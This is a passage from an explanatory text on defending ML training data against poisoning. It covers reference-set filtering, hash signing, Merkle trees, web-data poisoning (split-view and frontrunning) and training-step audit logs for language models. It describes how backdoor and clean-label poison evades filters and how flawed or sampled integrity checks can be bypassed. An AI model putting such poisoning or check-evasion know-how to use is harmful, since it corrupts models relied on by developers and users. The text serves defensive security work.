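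Small discrepancies are also hard to measure. An error rate calculated from 200 reference photos can easily be off by three percentage points, which is more than the difference between discrepancies of 0.02 and 0.04. A larger problem for security is that the discrepancy is measured over a whole source. If an attacker replaces 1% of a source's photos, no classifier's error rate on that source changes by more than one percentage point. The source would therefore keep nearly all its weight, even though 500 bad photos out of 50,000 may be enough for a backdoor.

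### What an example from elsewhere is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019) compare the value of labelled data from the target, the population the model is meant for, with that of labelled data from another source. The comparison depends on a number γ, the transfer exponent, for which any classifier with an error rate *e* above the best on the target must also have an error rate at least about *e*^γ above the best on the source. Then *n* source examples are worth roughly *n*^(1/γ) target examples.

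If we ignore constants, the company's 50,000 scraped photos would be worth about 50,000 checked ones when γ = 1. They would be worth about 224 when γ = 2, hardly more than the 200 it has already checked, and 37 when γ = 3.

The direction of the mismatch matters. Suppose a tenth of the main dataset resembles the target and the rest shows other animals and settings, all with correct labels. If one classifier is best for everything, another classifier's extra error on the target still adds a tenth as much to its error on the main dataset. This keeps γ at 1, and the other nine-tenths do no harm. A main dataset with almost no examples like the target is much less useful, and density-ratio weighting has the same problem.

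This suggests that a defender should keep unfamiliar data if its labels are correct. But the defender can't use the reference set to confirm labels for kinds of examples the set doesn't contain.

### Why a shift can look exactly like poison

Suppose the scraped photos include 1,000 night scenes of large-eared animals, all captioned "fox". The reference photos all show daylight scenes, and their foxes have smaller ears. The large-eared animals could be desert foxes with correct captions, or dogs whose captions an attacker has changed. The company would have the same 200 reference photos and 50,000 scraped photos in either case, so any algorithm must make the same decision in both. If it keeps the 1,000 photos, it accepts poison when the animals are dogs, and if it removes them, it loses good data when they are foxes.

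The mixture equation given earlier has the same ambiguity, because the part that differs from the reference set could be an attacker's photos or an honest group that the set lacks. In the semi-verified model, both count as bad because both fall outside the reference distribution. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know only about the population the reference set came from, but not for a company whose model has to work at night.

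A defender therefore needs a further assumption or further evidence. One common assumption is that the mix of photos may change but the correct label for a given photo doesn't. If the main dataset labels a photo "dog" and a nearly identical reference photo is labelled "fox", the defender can attribute the mismatch to a wrong label rather than a shift. This works only where the reference set has a nearly identical photo. Another assumption is that only the class proportions differ, so dogs may be more common in the main dataset but must look like the dogs in the reference set. Under this assumption, the desert foxes must be poison, which is wrong in the first world.

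Information about where and when the data arrived can also help distinguish poisoning from harmless differences. A thousand strange photos from many long-established websites are less likely to be poisoned than a thousand from one account opened last week. If the data drifts gradually, the engineers can recalibrate one sensor and see whether the difference disappears. A patient attacker could still spread the poison over many accounts, or increase it slowly enough to resemble the drift from an ageing machine.

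The most direct evidence comes from what the filter rejects. In the earlier example, the filter removed 900 bad photos and 2,450 good ones. If an employee checked 50 of them at random, about 37 would be good, and she would probably notice that nearly all of those were night scenes. The company could then add some checked night photos to its reference set and run the filter again. This works against wrongly labelled photos, but she would also approve most clean-label poison, and adding it to the reference set would teach the filter to accept more of it.

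In federated learning the server can't even make this check, because the rejected data never leaves the clients.

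## What does a cryptographic hash protect, and what does it leave open?

An attacker who can't get poisoned data past the company's 200 checked photos may find it easier to change the photos themselves. The photos are stored in a folder on a server, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could swap a picture or edit a label.

A cryptographic hash function can reveal whether data has changed. SHA-256, a common choice, turns data of any length into a 256-bit digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing even one bit in practice gives a very different one. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but no one knows a feasible way to find two that do. To match a given file's digest by trial and error, an attacker would need about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) attempts.

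An attacker who contributes to the reference set has an easier task, because he could look for any two photos with the same digest, one harmless and one poisoned. He would submit the harmless one and swap in the other after the employee has approved it. There are so many pairs to choose from that this takes only about 2^128 attempts, though a machine making a billion billion attempts per second would still need about ten trillion years. Researchers produced matching pairs for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, so MD5 isn't safe here.

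### From checked photos to a signed digest

The company can protect its reference set as follows:

1. An employee checks the 200 photos and their labels.
2. She puts them in a fixed order and format.
3. She computes the digest of the result.
4. She signs the digest.
5. She stores the signed digest where people who can change the photos can't change it.
6. Before every run, the training program recomputes the digest from the photos, verifies the signature and compares the two digests.
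7. If they differ, or if the signed digest is missing, the program stops and somebody investigates.

The order and format matter because a digest depends on the exact bytes. The same 200 photos in a different order are the same reference set but have a different digest. The format also has to separate the fields, because otherwise "photo 1, class 12" and "photo 11, class 2" could both be written as "112".

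The signature matters because, as *Modelstamp* (2026) points out, an attacker who can replace both a file and its unsigned digest can make the two match. The employee signs the digest with a private key that only she has, and anyone with the corresponding public key can verify the signature. Sigstore, a framework for signing software, works this way, according to *Sentry* (2025). An alternative that takes less computation uses one secret key to create and check a code, but then everyone who can check the reference set can also forge it.

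The digest should cover everything needed to interpret the photos. Suppose the labels are numbers, and a separate file records that 3 means "dog" and 4 means "fox". An attacker who swaps the two names in that file relabels every dog and fox without changing a photo or a numeric label. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on released models that exploits a similar gap. Developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings that come with it, and signing the whole bundle prevents the attack.

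### A tree of hashes

A single digest covers the whole set, so checking it requires all the data. A *Merkle tree* lets someone check one example at a time. The company hashes each photo together with its label, then keeps hashing the digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left, and signs it.

The table shows a tree with four photos. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters. In the last column, somebody has changed the label of photo 3 from "dog" to "fox".

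| Digest of | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Photo 1, "fox" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Photo 2, "fox" | e2b4 | e2b4 |
| Photo 3, "dog" (later "fox") | 91d0 | **3fa8** |
| Photo 4, "dog" | 5b66 | 5b66 |
| First pair of digests | d40a | d40a |
| Second pair of digests | 08f3 | **c97b** |
| Both pair digests (the root) | a65d | **1e92** |

To prove that the original photo 3 belongs to the set without showing the other three photos, the company gives an auditor the photo, its label and two digests, 5b66 and d40a. The auditor hashes the photo with its label to get 91d0, combines this with 5b66 to get 08f3, and combines d40a with 08f3 to get a65d, which matches the signed root.

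*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) states that a proof for *n* examples needs log₂ *n* digests, so each doubling of the set adds one. A set of 1,000 examples needs about ten digests, and a set of 50,000 needs about 16. The company doesn't need a tree for its own use, since it can rehash all 200 photos in seconds. Trees are more useful for very large datasets and for outsiders who can see only part of the data.

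### What a matching digest doesn't show

A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since somebody hashed it, but not that the data was clean at that time. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for proving which data went into a model, says that hashes can show that the builders trained on the data they claim to have used, but that somebody still has to check that data for manipulation.

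If one of the company's 200 photos is a clean-label poison that the employee missed, the hash protects it along with the other 199.

Time may also pass between inspection and hashing. If the employee checks the photos on Tuesday and hashes them on Friday, the digest will include any changes an intruder made on Wednesday. It is safer to compute the digest first, inspect the exact copy it describes, and sign the digest only after the inspection.

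### A check that can approve altered data

The January 2026 proposal dataRLsec shows how easily a hash check can go wrong. Pandian and Kshetri run the check as "Stage 0", before density-ratio weighting. If checking is on and a stored digest exists, the program compares the reference set's digest with the stored one. If none exists, it computes a digest from whatever reference set it finds and saves it.

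An attacker can therefore change the photos and delete the digest file. The program then creates a digest of the altered photos, and every later check passes. Security engineers call this approach *trust on first use*. It is reasonable if somebody supervises the first use, but not as an automatic response to a missing file.

The program also computes and saves a digest when checking is off. If this overwrites the old digest, as it appears to, one run with checking off is enough to make an earlier alteration look legitimate. Pandian and Kshetri don't mention signing the digest or storing it separately.

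As described in the paper, the program also aborts training when verification succeeds and continues when it fails. This is apparently a slip, but code that followed it literally would reject intact reference sets and accept altered ones. A simple test would have exposed the mistake, but the paper reports no test of the check. Its pictures of a simulated HalfCheetah before and after poisoning show only the effect of poisoning.

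Most of this is easy to fix. A separate program should create the digest, and somebody should run it deliberately after inspecting the data. The training program should be able to read the digest but not write it, and it should treat a missing digest as a mismatch.

### Signing every stage

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes a more thorough design. His example is a model that recognises vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and reports that the resulting model misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so getting every truck wrong would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

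Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If the original model recognised most trucks, a model that missed nearly all of them should have been more than a percentage point less accurate. Variation between training runs may have hidden the drop, or the original model may already have been poor at recognising trucks. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, although he says the training data contained about 182.

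The attack needs no access to the recordings, only to the file of labels. In Dahme's design, each stage of preparing the data therefore signs its output, and the next stage verifies the signature before using it. The final dataset goes into a Merkle tree, in which each leaf is

SHA-256(identifier, label, digest of the recording, digest of the processed recording)

The builders can publish the root in an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them. The training program checks the data against the root before loading it and aborts on a mismatch. Unlike in dataRLsec, an attacker can't delete the old root and let the program create a new one.

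As evidence that the defence works, Dahme shows the error message that a changed label file produces. This shows that the check runs. We hardly need an experiment to show that a changed label alters the root, because that follows from how the tree works. It would be more useful to know how often legitimate changes stop the training, and whether an intruder who can edit the labels can also access the signing keys.

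Dahme says the design eliminates the trust assumptions that both of his attacks exploit, but his list of possible attackers includes a compromised label supplier. Such a supplier could deliver 48 false labels before anyone signs them. The signatures would then help investigators identify the supplier, but they wouldn't keep the false labels out of the training data.

### Web data that changes, and web data that was bad from the start

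Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attacks on web data, and hashes stop only one of them, *split-view poisoning*. In this attack, described earlier, somebody buys expired domains and swaps the pictures at their addresses. If the dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each picture alongside its address, the downloader can discard every picture that doesn't match.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied began to publish SHA-256 digests. Publishing digests isn't enough if download scripts don't check them. Two older collections of face images already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

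In *frontrunning*, an attacker edits an article shortly before it is copied into a dataset. This is possible on Wikipedia because it regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles and copies them in a predictable order. A moderator may undo the edit an hour later, but the snapshot still contains it. From the timing of past snapshots and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. For other languages, the estimates range from about 1% to 25%.

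A hash doesn't help here because the text was already bad when Wikipedia recorded it, so every later download matches the digest. The researchers suggest taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. The company could likewise wait before accepting newly posted photos into its reference set.

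Hash checks on web data can also discard a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode pictures, and any of these changes breaks the match.

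At that rate, if the company had saved only the addresses of its 200 photos, it would have about 67 usable ones after five years. Those might come mostly from websites that rarely change, which would also make the set less representative. Text has the same problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that two passages with the same meaning have different digests if their wording differs even slightly.

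A *perceptual hash* gives similar pictures similar digests, so it tolerates resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the right hash. Clean-label poisons that differ only faintly from real photos may pass even without being designed to. If the reference set is small, and copyright and privacy rules allow it, the company can avoid this trade-off by keeping exact copies of the photos.

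### Between the check and the training run

If a program checks a file's hash and then opens the file again to use it, an attacker who controls the disk can swap the file in between. Training may also take days and read the same photos many times, which gives the attacker more chances. The simplest remedy is to read the photos into memory once, hash that copy and use it throughout, which is easy with 200 photos.

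The program usually resizes or crops the photos before using them, and an attacker could alter that code instead of the photos, so Dahme's tree covers the processed recordings as well as the originals. Some systems also keep the data inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the computer that releases it only to code with an approved digest.

### Stolen keys and old versions

An attacker with the employee's private key can sign an altered reference set, and every check will pass, so the key should not be on the servers that hold the photos or run the training. A public log also helps, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one modelled on Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites. The log would stop a compromised maintainer from quietly giving different people different versions of a dataset. An attacker with a stolen key could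 still add a false entry, but anyone watching the log could see it.

A large quantum computer could break today's common signature schemes. Dahme worries that attackers could save signed records now and forge new ones years later, so he uses ML-DSA, a newer scheme that should withstand quantum computers. That protection matters if the records must stay trustworthy for a decade. A stolen key is probably the more urgent risk for a reference set that the company signs again every year.

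Sometimes the company has a good reason to change the set, for example to add the night photos that its filter wrongly rejected. The digest then changes too, and the training program can't distinguish a correction from an attack. Each update therefore needs a new version number, a new signed digest, and a record of what changed and who approved it.

Old versions are also a risk because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 3 contained a poisoned photo and the company removed it in version 4. If an attacker restores version 3, it will pass any check that requires only a valid signature. The company should therefore specify which version each training run must use.

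### What governments and standards ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend most of the measures described here:

- Curators should attach a hash to each piece of raw data, and downloaders should discard whatever doesn't match.
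- The original data should carry a signature, and whoever makes a later change should sign that change.
- Permanently resized or cropped pictures should become new entries, with a note of what changed.
- Builders should verify the database at each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies acknowledge that this doesn't work for data crawled from the open web, such as the company's 50,000 scraped photos, because nobody has an original, curated copy to hash. For such data, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists. They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but such a certificate doesn't cover poison that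 nobody has found yet.

Many organisations already keep a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with the backing of agencies from several other countries, sets out the latest minimum requirements. The new fields include each component's hash and the signature of whoever wrote the list, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). Separate G7 guidance (2026) on AI systems has a section on the identity and provenance of datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

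SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for such lists. Both can record a dataset and its hash, but neither ties the dataset cryptographically to the model trained on it, according to *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025). Their format, TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), adds signed and versioned records that link each dataset to the training code, the settings and the finished model. If the company had recorded its reference set along with the training data and later found a poisoned photo in version 3 of the set, it could look up every model that depended on that version.

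The comparison comes from TAIBOM's developers and is somewhat harsh on the older formats. Their summary table lists SPDX and CycloneDX as having no way to detect dataset tampering, although the text says that CycloneDX supports hash-based integrity checks. The same table lists "data poisoning detection" as a use of TAIBOM, but TAIBOM's hashes can detect only poison added after signing.

Safronov and colleagues also acknowledge that "trusted" data in their sense isn't necessarily secure, because the scheme depends on honest suppliers and safe keys, and that they have no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. For datasets too large to sign in full, they suggest signing a sample, but if the sample is a random 1% of the records, an attacker who changes 48 records has about a 62% chance of missing all the signed ones. This problem doesn't affect a reference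 set of 200, which the company can easily sign in full.

### Did the training use the data that somebody signed?

Even a perfect check of the files doesn't show an outsider what went into the model, because the company could sign one dataset and train on another. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this for language models with a system that records every training step. Each entry contains a hash of the data used in that step and short fingerprints of the model before and after it. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so nobody can later remove or replace an entry unnoticed. The system reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and checks that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

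Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer than usual. They report that the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

In those tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the training run. If the trainer uses undeclared data in 500 steps and the system repeats 1% of all steps, the chance that it repeats none of the 500 is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If the trainer can fit the poison into five steps, the chance that the system repeats none of them is about 95%. Poison this concentrated might have less effect on the model, but the reported tests don't cover it.

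The system also relies on a small program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify this program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. They call this an engineering assumption, and a determined trainer would have every opportunity to study the program.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid that assumption. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for one type of model. It shows that the builder trained the model on the dataset behind a published digest, without revealing the dataset or the model. But these proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per training step for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with two billion parameters could need about three minutes per step, and training usually takes many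 thousands of steps.

All these methods concern the data a model trains on, but many defences use the reference set before training, to filter the main dataset or calculate weights. A record of the training steps would show which of the 50,000 photos the company used, but not whether it chose them by comparing them with the right 200. The company would have to record the filtering separately, with digests of the reference set, the main dataset, the filter's code and the list of photos it kept. An auditor with access to all of these could then rerun the filter and compare the lists.
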